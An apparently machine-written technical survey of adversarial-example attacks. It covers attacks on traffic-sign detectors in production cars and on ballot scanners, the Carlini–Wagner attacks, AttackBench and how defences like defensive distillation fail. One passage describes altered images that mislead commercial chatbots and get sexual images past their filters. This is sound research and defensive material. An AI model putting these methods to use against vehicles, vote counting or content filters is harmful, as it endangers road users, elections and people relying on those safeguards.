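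Wang and colleagues applied this calculation to new measurements on research detectors, using white-box attacks and typical road speeds. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues hid the stop sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. Its frame average was 56.8%, but its calculated success against a car with a memory was 6.6%. The corresponding figures were 47.5% and 5.2% for the attack by Jia and colleagues, and 87.1% and 45.1% for the one by Zhao and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues also designed an attack that makes a fake stop sign appear. Its frame average was about a third of their hiding attack's, but its calculated success against a car with a memory was 87.6%.

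The formula probably underestimates how often hiding attacks succeed, because it treats the moments as independent. A pattern that works at 20 metres is more likely than usual to work at 18. The low test speed also gave the cars more chances to detect the sign, since a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 miles per hour but only about 2 seconds at 30 miles per hour.

Memory also cannot explain all the failures. Car 1 did not store signs in this way, yet all six versions of the attacks failed on it, while Car 2 did store them and was the only car on which any attack worked. Wang and colleagues call memory only one potential major factor. Poor transfer from the research models to the cars' own models may explain much of the low success rate.

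### Planting a sign instead of hiding one

A later attack took the easier direction, making a detector read an image as a traffic sign when a person would not. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made such images with a diffusion model, which generates pictures from text descriptions. The images could go on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt, so the attacker need not touch a real sign.

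Researchers tested the images on two commercial cars, using a 5 km/h speed limit for one and a "Children Crossing" sign for the other. They drove each car past the image ten times in each scenario, with the image either straight ahead or off to the side, and cleared the car's memory between runs. The cars displayed the fake sign in 97% of runs.

This result is compatible with the 6.67% that Wang and colleagues found, because their attacks had to keep the sign hidden throughout the approach, whereas a fake sign may need only one detection. The two teams also used different attacks and sign types, so the gap is weak evidence of how much attacks improved in a year.

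Ma and colleagues counted what appeared on the dashboard or central screen and did not measure whether the cars braked. In a separate simulation, a driving system stopped for the fake stop sign in all ten trials. The images were somewhat conspicuous. Of 121 people who judged the pictures, only 21% saw a real sign in the attack images, but only 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life.

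There is weaker evidence that another traffic-sign attack from late 2025, the edge patches of Ji and colleagues, would work in practice. The tests they list among their contributions cover four research networks and printed signs photographed from different distances and angles, but no production car. Their success rate is therefore not comparable to the 97% for commercial cars.

### Ballots

A machine that counts paper ballots also reads printed images, but it scans them flat and from a fixed distance. In the scenario Mahmood and colleagues studied, an attacker compromises the company that prints the ballots and adds faint noise to the empty bubble beside one candidate's name, so that the machine counts the bubble as filled in. The noise has to be subtle because voters look at the ballot before they mark it. The scenario therefore comes closer than the stop sign to what Gilmer and colleagues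 had failed to find, a realistic attack that has to be subtle.

The six models ranged from a linear classifier with about 2,000 parameters to vision transformers with more than 56 million. All six failed on the digital images, but after the images were printed and scanned, only the linear classifier and the CaiT transformer still misclassified most of the altered bubbles.

The linear classifier's failure under attack matters less because, after printing, it also misread 15.2% of blank bubbles that nobody had attacked, so no election office could use it. CaiT's failure is more worrying because it read all the clean bubbles correctly. When the perturbation was limited to 8/255 instead of 16/255, though, the printed attack succeeded against CaiT only 2.6% of the time.

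An attack does not need a high success rate to change a close election. Mahmood and colleagues give an example in which 12% of voters leave a contest blank, the leader has 41.5% of all ballots and the rival has 39.5%. Every ballot carries the noise in the rival's bubble, and the machine misreads it 10% of the time:

- Misread blank ballots add 1.2 percentage points to the rival's total, which becomes 40.7%.
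- When the machine misreads a ballot marked for the leader, it sees two votes and returns the ballot. If 30% of these voters submit it anyway, neither candidate gets the vote, and the leader drops to about 40.3%.

The rival now wins even though the classifier's robust accuracy is 90%, which would be an excellent result on most image benchmarks. The example requires an attack that succeeds 10% of the time, and the printed attack fooled the Twins transformer more often than that.

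It is unclear whether real vote-counting machines use classifiers like these, because by 2025 no manufacturer had obtained certification under the newest federal guidelines, which require manufacturers to disclose how their machines read a mark. The paper ballots would also still be available for an audit after an attack, and an audit can reveal a wrong result, though not always its cause.

### Why physical tests are hard to compare

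These tests differ in almost everything that could affect the result, including what counts as one success.

| Test | Target | Tries per condition | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, A4 prints | YOLO, from two distances | 100 prints for each attack on the detector | The detector missed the sign in a photograph |
| Wang and colleagues | Four production cars at 5 mph | 3 drives | The car did not display a real sign |
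| Ma and colleagues | Two production cars | 10 drives | The car displayed a fake sign |
| Mahmood and colleagues | Six research classifiers | 500 bubbles | The classifier read a blank bubble as filled in |

The samples are small because physical tests are slow. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car, since they had to change the sign by hand and drive back to the start each time. They estimated that 30 drives per attack would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change and affect the results. Even so, they ran more trials of each attack than earlier researchers, who had tried each one only once on commercial cars.

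Results also vary because researchers have to rebuild attacks whose code is missing. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attack by Zhao and colleagues and tested it on the same research model at the same distances, it succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% in the original paper. They suspect the gap comes from differences in settings and in the photographs used to build the attack. This gap of 24 percentage points is larger than many of the improvements reported for new attacks.

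No shared protocol fixes the camera, distances, lighting and number of tries. A clean sign tested under the same conditions is perhaps the most useful control, because without it a reader cannot tell whether the attack hid the sign or the detector would have missed it anyway. In the A4 test, for example, YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs at 1.5 metres.

### Adversarial images for commercial chatbots

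Attackers have a reason to keep their changes invisible when they target vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, because users assume that the model sees what they see. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images so that the model would confidently describe something else. In their examples, a model says a dangerous drug is safe to take during pregnancy, and a shopping assistant recommends the watch the attacker chose.

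The researchers had no access to the weights of the commercial models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. They ran ordinary PGD on several public versions of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common space, and relied on the attacks transferring to the commercial models. In hundreds of attacks meant to make a model misidentify a person or to get sexual images past a filter, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six commercial models.

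In these digital attacks, the models received the altered files directly, with no printer or camera in between, so the results give no evidence about printed images. The limitation hardly matters for this use, because people normally post and upload pictures as files. An attacker can also try several versions in private and post only one that works, which is why Zhang and colleagues regard their success rates as lower bounds.

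The attacker can change how the model interprets an image, but not the other information the model relies on. When the researchers asked Grok to confirm the death of a famous billionaire, it refused because it found no supporting reports. They then took an image of a headline announcing that a billionaire had died and altered it so that Grok interpreted it as a portrait of the man. When they asked "who is it?", Grok correctly named the person in the portrait, but a reader who saw only the headline would take the answer as confirmation that he was dead.

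## The Carlini–Wagner attacks

To measure a model's robustness, a researcher needs to know how small a change can be and still fool the model. An attack that makes needlessly large changes makes the model look more robust than it is. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner built three attacks that search for the smallest change, one for each of the L0, L2 and L∞ distances. They used these attacks to break defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped earlier attacks, and proposed them as a baseline test for new defences.

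### Smallest change or fixed budget

Carlini and Wagner took up the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed in 2013, which was to find the smallest change δ that makes the network give a picture $x$ a chosen label $t$. They allowed other distances besides L2. An attack that tries to solve this problem is called a minimum-distance attack. FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, where the tester chooses a limit ε and the attack raises the loss as far as it can within that limit. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) explains why the fixed-budget problem is easier. PGD can enforce its limit by moving a point outside the limit back to the nearest allowed one, but there is no such simple way to move a picture to the nearest point that a network labels "gibbon".

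A minimum-distance attack gives a distance for every image, from which a tester can work out robust accuracy at any budget. If the attack needs distances of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0 to flip five images, robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.6 and 40% at a budget of 1.0. A fixed-budget attack would need a separate run for each budget. Testing several budgets matters because, as Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, an attack can do well at one and badly at another. As with any attack, the results are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

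### Seven candidate penalties

Like Szegedy and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner replaced the requirement that the network choose the target class with a penalty. They minimised

$$D(x,x+\delta) + c\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where $D$ is the chosen distance, $f$ is a penalty designed to be zero or negative only when the network chooses the target class, and the constant $c$ sets how much the penalty counts against the distance. The usual penalty was cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner compared it with six alternatives on 1,000 attacks on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The table gives the results for random target classes. Its last column shows the average L2 distance of the successful attacks, relative to that of the logit margin.

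| Penalty | Success rate | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 1.25 |
| Gap between the highest other probability and the target's | 44% | 0.93 |
| Smoothed version of the probability gap | 44% | 1.00 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 55% | 1.16 |
| Another logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 1.03 |
| Logit margin | 100% | 1.00 |
| Smoothed version of the logit margin | 100% | 1.02 |

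The probability gap's low figure of 0.93 is misleading, because it leaves out the 56% of attacks that failed, which were probably the harder ones. The logit margin had the shortest distances of the four penalties that always succeeded. It measures how far the target's logit is behind the highest of the others:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; 0\Big)$$

where $Z_i(x')$ is the logit of class $i$ for the altered picture $x'$.

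Probabilities make poor penalties because softmax keeps them nearly constant when the network is confident. If the network gives the correct class a logit of 20 and the target a logit of 3, raising the target's logit to 4 lowers the logit margin from 17 to 16 but raises the target's probability only from about 0.00000004 to 0.00000011. $c$ therefore has to be enormous for gradient descent to change the picture at all. Once the picture has changed a little, the probabilities start changing quickly, and the same $c$ makes the penalty outweigh the distance. Carlini and Wagner found that the penalty based on how far the target's probability falls below 0.5 needed an average $c$ of about a million.

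They called cross-entropy the worst of the seven and blamed the same problem, although in their own results it always succeeded and three other penalties often failed. The explanation fits if the cross-entropy is computed for the correct class, because a confident network already gives that class a probability near 1 and the slope starts out tiny. It doesn't fit for the target class, where the logarithm undoes most of the flattening and the slope with respect to the target's logit is close to −1 from the start. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives a reason that applies in both cases. The logit margin reaches zero as soon as the target class wins, and from then on the attack only has to reduce the distance. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the attack keeps accepting a larger distance in return for higher confidence.

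The attack therefore needs the network's output before softmax. The code for the L0 attack, *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), stops with an error if the outputs look like probabilities.

### The L2 attack

The L2 attack combines the logit margin with the squared L2 distance. It also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1, and it does this by optimising a new variable $w_i$ for each pixel value:

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i)+1\big)$$

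The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so every $w_i$ gives a valid pixel. For example, $w_i=0$ gives 0.5, $w_i=2$ gives 0.982 and $w_i=-1$ gives 0.119. The attack then minimises the following over $w$, with no constraints left:

$$\big\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)-x\big\|_2^2 + c\cdot f\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\big)$$

Carlini and Wagner also tried clipping the pixels after each step, as PGD does. This can disturb optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because the clipping changes the picture without updating the momentum. They also tried clipping inside the function being minimised, but a pixel pushed far beyond 1 then has a gradient of zero and can get stuck. In the tests with the logit margin, clipping inside the function increased the average distance by 18% compared with tanh, while clipping after each step reduced it by 2%. The main benefit of tanh is therefore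 that it works with any optimiser, since it doesn't find noticeably closer examples than clipping after each step.

Carlini and Wagner used the Adam optimiser, a form of gradient descent that sets each variable's step from its recent gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum produced equally close examples but took much longer.

#### Choosing c

The right value of $c$ is different for every picture. A simplified case with a single pixel shows why. Suppose the target's logit starts 2 behind and catches up by 4 for each unit of change δ. The attack minimises

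$$\delta^2 + c\cdot\max(2-4\delta,\;0)$$

The target class's logit equals the highest other logit at δ = 0.5. If $c$ is 0.1, the minimum is at δ = 0.2, where the target's logit is still 1.2 too low, so the attack fails. Any other $c$ below 0.25 also fails, and at 0.25 the minimum reaches δ = 0.5. A larger $c$ would cause no problem in this simple case, but in a real network it makes the first steps move quickly in whichever direction lowers the penalty fastest, which may not lead to the closest adversarial example.

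Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that works, trying a smaller value after each success and a larger one after each failure. In 70% of cases, the smallest working $c$ gave a distance within 5% of the best they found for any $c$, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. The search has to cover a wide range. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, the best values ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000, and adversarially trained networks often needed larger values than ordinary ones.

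#### Restarts and rounding

Like PGD, the attack can restart from several random points in case gradient descent gets stuck in a local minimum, where every small step makes the result worse even though a better solution exists further away. It picks these points from a ball around the original picture, with a radius equal to the distance from that picture to the closest adversarial example found so far.

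The result must be a valid image file, so each pixel value is rounded to a whole number from 0 to 255. Rounding hardly matters when an attack changes pixels by 10%, but it can undo the much smaller changes this attack makes. When this happened, Carlini and Wagner adjusted one pixel at a time until the attack succeeded again. This always worked, and their reported success rates are for the rounded images.

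### Setting the confidence of the mistake

An adversarial example at the smallest possible distance is barely over the decision boundary, so the slightest difference between two networks may stop it from transferring. For attacks that need a more confident mistake, the logit margin has a confidence parameter κ (kappa):

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Take a picture with the logits (5, 3, 1) and the second class as the target. The highest other logit is 5, so the target is 2 behind. The penalty is max(2, 0) = 2 at κ = 0 and max(2, −20) = 2 at κ = 20. At this stage κ makes no difference. It only determines when the attack can stop pushing:

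| Logits | Target's position | Penalty at κ = 0 | Penalty at κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | 2 behind | 2 | 2 |
| (4, 4.5, 1) | 0.5 ahead | 0 | −0.5 |
| (1, 21.5, 0.5) | 20.5 ahead | 0 | −20 |

In the second row, the penalty is already at its minimum when κ = 0, so the attack turns to reducing the distance. When κ = 20, the attack can still lower the penalty until the target's logit leads by 20, which usually requires changing the picture more.

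To test how κ affects transfer, Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and attacked one of them. The share of examples that also fooled the other network rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. Testing a defence only on transferred examples with κ = 0 may therefore be an unnecessarily weak test. κ should still be 0 when the attack is used to measure distances.

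### The L0 attack

The L0 distance counts the pixels that have changed, so slightly adjusting a pixel that has already changed doesn't affect it. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent can't use it to find which pixels could be left unchanged.

Carlini and Wagner instead begin with every pixel free to change and remove pixels one by one:

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that are still free.
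2. For each pixel, multiply the change by the gradient of the penalty at the altered picture. This estimates how much the pixel contributes to the attack.
3. Restore the pixel that contributes least to its original value and freeze it.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last success.

Suppose the L2 attack changes one pixel by 0.02 and another by 0.10, and the penalty's gradient has size 5 at the first and 0.1 at the second. Multiplying each change by its gradient gives contributions of 0.1 and 0.01, so the attack freezes the second pixel, even though it changed five times as much. Freezing the pixel that had changed least instead gave results with 1.5 times as many altered pixels.

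Each round starts from the previous solution, which saves a lot of time because freezing one more pixel rarely changes the solution much. Carlini's code also freezes several pixels per round, up to 3 when 100 pixels differ from the original. The final set of unfrozen pixels is minimal in the sense that the attack could not shrink it further, but a different, smaller set may exist.

### The L∞ attack

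The gradient of the L∞ distance is nonzero only for the pixel with the largest change. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The distance term reduces only the first change, while the penalty for missing the target class may increase both. After one step the changes might be 0.48 and 0.51, and the distance term then reduces only the second. Gradient descent can go back and forth like this without making progress.

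The L∞ attack instead charges for every change above a threshold τ (tau):

$$\text{minimise}\quad c\cdot f(x+\delta)+\sum_i \max\big(|\delta_i|-\tau,\;0\big)$$

With τ = 0.45, changes of 0.50 and 0.49 add 0.05 and 0.04 to the sum, so gradient descent reduces both at once. The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the last solution. Eighteen such reductions bring τ down to 0.15. As in the L0 attack, $c$ starts very low and doubles after each failure.

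### Comparison with earlier attacks

Carlini and Wagner tested their attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They compared the results with those of FGSM, its iterated form and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which grows the set of altered pixels instead of shrinking it. For FGSM and its iterated form, they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. The table shows the average distance for successful attacks with random target classes, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, with the success rate in brackets.

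| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini–Wagner | 16 (100%) | 13 (100%) | 410 (100%) |
| L0 | JSMA, better of two versions | 45 (100%) | 58 (100%) | could not run |
| L2 | Carlini–Wagner | 1.76 (100%) | 0.33 (100%) | 0.96 (100%) |
| L∞ | Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |
| L∞ | Iterated FGSM | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) |
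| L∞ | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

The L0 attack improved most on earlier work. JSMA considers pixels in pairs, and an ImageNet picture has too many pairs for that to be practical. On ImageNet the L0 attack changed 410 pixels, more than on the smaller pictures but only 0.5% of the total, compared with 2% on MNIST.

The main rival attack for the L2 distance was DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. DeepFool accepts any wrong class, so Carlini and Wagner compared it with their own attack's result for the easiest target class. Their attack needed an average distance of 1.36 on MNIST, compared with DeepFool's 2.11. On CIFAR-10 the distances were 0.17 and 0.85, and on ImageNet 0.32 and 0.91. DeepFool would therefore have overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the CIFAR-10 network by a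 factor of five.

The L∞ attack was only slightly better than the iterated form of FGSM. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the iterated attack found examples closer to the original images, at a distance of 0.0078 compared with 0.0092, although Carlini and Wagner describe their attacks as never worse than earlier ones. They also write that they could give an ImageNet picture any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one brightness step. That cannot hold for every picture and label, since the average distance of 0.006 is about one and a half steps.

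Carlini and Wagner also started from an entirely black picture and looked for the smallest change that made the network classify it as each digit. In an earlier version of this experiment with JSMA, people could recognise a 0, 2, 3 and 5 in the results. With the new attacks, none of the digits were recognisable. JSMA had changed the picture more than necessary, so the earlier result could have wrongly suggested that a picture had to look something like a digit for the network to classify it as one.

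### How close the attack comes to the true minimum

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how close the Carlini–Wagner attack comes to the true minimum distortion, which comparing attacks cannot show. They used Reluplex, a program that can prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance. Starting from an example found by the attack, they repeatedly used Reluplex to check whether a closer one existed, narrowing the range until they knew the minimum to within 0.001.

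Because such proofs are slow, the network had only 72 hidden neurons, though it classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. The experiment used ten digits with nine target classes each. For the L∞ distance, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases, in which the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the average true minimum was 0.038. On an adversarially trained copy of the network, it finished 81 cases, with an average of 0.211 for the attack and 0.193 for the true minimum. In both sets, the closest adversarial example was on average about 12% closer than the one the attack had found.

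In many cases the gap was much larger than the average. The true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a local minimum. When this happened for one target class, it tended to happen for others from the same picture. Random restarts did not help much, although a small step towards the true minimum was enough to correct the direction of gradient descent. So a tester who gets the same distance from several restarts can't assume that it is the smallest.

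These results support using the attack as a measuring tool, but only on a tiny network and mostly in the cases Reluplex could finish. Nobody has comparable proofs for networks of the size people use, where local minima could be a bigger or smaller problem.

### What the attacks cost

The binary search makes the L2 attack slow. In the comparison of penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ and took 10,000 steps for each, or 200,000 steps for one picture and one target. The strongest PGD attack in the CIFAR-10 table at the start took 20 steps. They estimated that their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but no attack took more than a few minutes per picture. That is fast enough for an attacker, but inconvenient for someone testing thousands of images and far too slow for adversarial training, which needs new examples at every training step.

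Rony and colleagues designed an L2 attack called DDN (decoupled direction and norm) that doesn't use $c$. At each step it follows the gradient to update the direction of the change, then rescales the whole change to a chosen length. The next length is slightly shorter if the picture already fools the network and slightly longer if it doesn't. This lets the attack close in on the decision boundary while still improving its direction. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures with any wrong class allowed, DDN took less than 10 minutes and found adversarial examples closer to the originals than the Carlini–Wagner attack did in over 35 hours.

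### AttackBench

By the 2020s there were many attacks, and each new paper compared them in its own way. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions on five CIFAR-10 networks, and some of them also on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 predictions and gradient computations combined per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps. Fixed-budget attacks had to search for the smallest ε that worked, so every attack produced a distance for each image.

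They score each attack by how close it comes to the best result that any of the attacks found. Let $A$ be the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget, which is small for a strong attack. Let $A^*$ be the area when each image gets the shortest distance found by any attack, $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which that combined attack brings accuracy to zero, and ρ the accuracy without an attack. The score, which they call optimality, is

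$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}$$

For example, suppose a network labels three images correctly and the best distances are 1, 2 and 3. Then $\varepsilon_0$ is 3 and $A^*$ is the average distance, 2. An attack that finds distances of 1, 2.5 and 3 has an area of 2.17, so its score is 0.83/1, or 83%.

The table shows scores for five software libraries' implementations of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, with DDN for comparison. The middle columns give the scores on an undefended network and a strong adversarially trained one, and the last column gives the average over all five CIFAR-10 networks.

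| Attack and library | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, AdvLib | 96.0% | 94.4% | 81.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, Foolbox | 95.8% | 94.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, CleverHans | 95.5% | 95.5% | 78.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ART | 84.8% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, TorchAttacks | 65.3% | 84.4% | 64.8% |
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0% | 96.6% | 92.9% |

The best versions are still close to the leading attacks on these two networks. They do much worse on some of the others, including one with certified training, where no version scored above 60.3% and DDN scored 88.7%.

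The choice of library matters as much as the choice of attack. With no limit on the distance, the Foolbox version eventually fooled the adversarially trained network on every image, the TorchAttacks version on 72.9% and the ART version on 61.2%. A tester who used only ART could have concluded that more than a third of the images were safe from any change. Cinà and colleagues found that some implementations compute the gradients of the two logits in the margin separately, which doubles the gradient calls per step. Gradient calls took up about three quarters of the ART version's allowance.

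The L∞ attack does less well by current standards. It averaged 62% to 63% in the two libraries tested, about the same as single-step FGSM with a search over ε. The AdvLib version fooled one network on every image but scored only 0.6% on that network, because the changes were far larger than necessary. AttackBench includes no results for the L0 attack. The best L0 score on CIFAR-10 was 98.4%, for σ-zero, a 2024 attack.

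The limit of 2,000 calls puts the Carlini–Wagner attacks at a disadvantage. Most implementations default to 10,000 steps for each value of $c$, but Cinà and colleagues had to fit the whole search into about 1,000. Each setting involves a tradeoff between strength and speed, according to the notes with the original code, *nn robust attacks* (Carlini, 2016). The low scores therefore show that the attacks are inefficient, and they might find closer examples with more time. But a tester with fixed computing time would now do better to start with DDN or another leading attack. No attack scored 100%, and Cinà and colleagues recommend testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones.

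Using logits has held up better than the attacks themselves. AttackBench includes two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a later loss that divides the logit margin by another gap between logits so that their overall scale cancels out. On ImageNet with the L2 distance, the cross-entropy version scored 36.2% and the logit-based version scored 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues point out the difference in loss, though the code may differ in other ways too.

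## How a defence can stop an attack without being robust

An attack that follows gradients fails if the gradients are useless, even when adversarial examples lie close to the original picture. Defensive distillation, a training method that Papernot and colleagues published in 2016, stopped attacks in this way and seemed to cut their success rate from 95% to 0.5%. In the same year, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried on networks trained this way.

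### Defensive distillation

Ordinary distillation trains a small network to reproduce the probabilities of a large one. The defensive version uses two networks of the same size and adds a temperature $T$ to softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The logits (5, 3, 1) give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at $T=1$, but 0.340, 0.333 and 0.327 at $T=100$. The method has four steps:

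1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with softmax at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. For a handwritten 7 that looks a little like a 1, these "soft labels" might be 0.8 for the class 7 and 0.2 for the class 1.
3. Teach a second network of the same shape to match the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
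4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

Soft labels contain more information than a single correct class, so they should reduce overfitting. If adversarial examples were blind spots caused by overfitting, soft labels should also make them rarer. In the first results on MNIST, the success rate of attacks fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100.

### Why the gradients disappeared

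At a temperature of 100, softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network has to produce much larger logits to make a confident prediction. The fourth step removes the division, but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

Suppose an ordinary network outputs the logits (5, 3, 1) and the first class is correct. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct logit is the probability of the correct class minus 1, which is −0.13. If the logits are 100 times larger, (500, 300, 100), the size of this slope falls to about $e^{-200}$, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The slopes for the other two logits also round to zero, so backpropagation gives every pixel a gradient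 of zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves the picture unchanged.

Multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change which one is largest, so it can't move the decision boundary. Every adversarial example for the original network would still work.

The original tests used JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, and based it on the network's probabilities. A version that uses logits avoids the rounding but failed for a different reason. This version avoids pixels that raise the logits of other classes, even classes that the network has no chance of predicting. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class's probability at practically zero, but the attack gives this change as much weight as a 10-point change in the leading class's logit. Distillation makes these irrelevant changes larger, so the attack rejects more of the pixels that would help.

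### How the defence broke

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) first broke the defence with only small changes to JSMA. The modified attack divided the logits by the temperature before applying softmax, which restored the gradient, and chose pixels in a simpler way. It produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of digits and changed 36 pixels on average. On an undefended network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. The attack was adapted to distilled networks, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation made the network weaker, but it does show that little of the claimed protection remained.

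Dividing the logits did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why, so rounding may not be the only reason attacks failed.

Their three later attacks use the logit margin, which doesn't pass through softmax, and succeeded on 100% of images. The table shows the average distances they needed for random target classes.

| Distance | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, distilled |
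|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the changes needed to fool the network grew by about 80% in both L2 and L∞ distance. Even so, the L∞ distance was still only 0.023, or about six brightness steps out of 255.

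They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell as the temperature rose, as in the original work. For the new L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and average distance was −0.05. Raising the temperature therefore defeated the older attack without making the network more robust.

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation by attacking an undefended network and testing the resulting adversarial examples on a distilled one. Every example transferred when they raised the confidence parameter κ to 40, about twice the value needed between two undefended networks. This attack uses no gradients from the defended network, so it can work even when a defence blocks them completely. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a defence also show that high-confidence examples fail to transfer to it.

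### Rounding without a defence

Ordinary training can cause the same problem. Mahmood and colleagues found it in their undefended ballot classifiers. For one image of a marked bubble, a ResNet-20 output the logits 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but both it and the gradient came out as zero. A similar image with the logits 18.5 and −18.1 gave a usable gradient. In one version of the network, the first gradient was zero for all 1,000 ordinary bubbles they tested. Starting the attack from a random point did not reliably help, because the gradient could still become zero after the first step.

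An attacker can avoid this by using the logit margin, as Mahmood and colleagues did, or by rescaling the logits. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, multiplies them by a constant and then computes the cross-entropy. With a constant of 1, the logits (500, 300, 100) become (2.5, 1.5, 0.5), and the slope for the correct logit is back to −0.33. Yu and colleagues derive the constant from an analysis of rounding errors, and report that the resulting loss gives stronger attacks than ordinary cross-entropy or the logit margin on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

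### Three kinds of useless gradient

In gradient masking, a defence makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker but does not remove the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies defences whose design causes this masking. It describes three kinds of useless gradient and a way around each.

#### Shattered gradients

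A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a non-differentiable step. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 gives the same row, so the gradient is zero.

Rounding a network's numbers can stop an attack without making the network robust, even when the purpose of rounding is to save memory. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes this as a side effect of heavy quantisation, which stores the numbers at low precision so that the network can run on small devices. An attacker can build the adversarial example on a full-precision copy and then use it against the quantised network.

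For shattered gradients in general, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but replaces the troublesome step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If the defence is a preprocessing step $g$ that changes the picture only slightly, the attacker can treat it as if it did nothing:

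$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Here $f$ is the loss as a function of the picture the classifier receives. Xu and colleagues later used the same approximation to account for the effect of printing in their attack.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest quarter, so that 0.60 becomes 0.50. The attacker computes the gradient at 0.50, finds that a brighter pixel would raise the loss, and brightens the original pixel by 0.01. The classifier still receives 0.50 after two such steps, but the third brings the pixel to 0.63, which rounds to 0.75.

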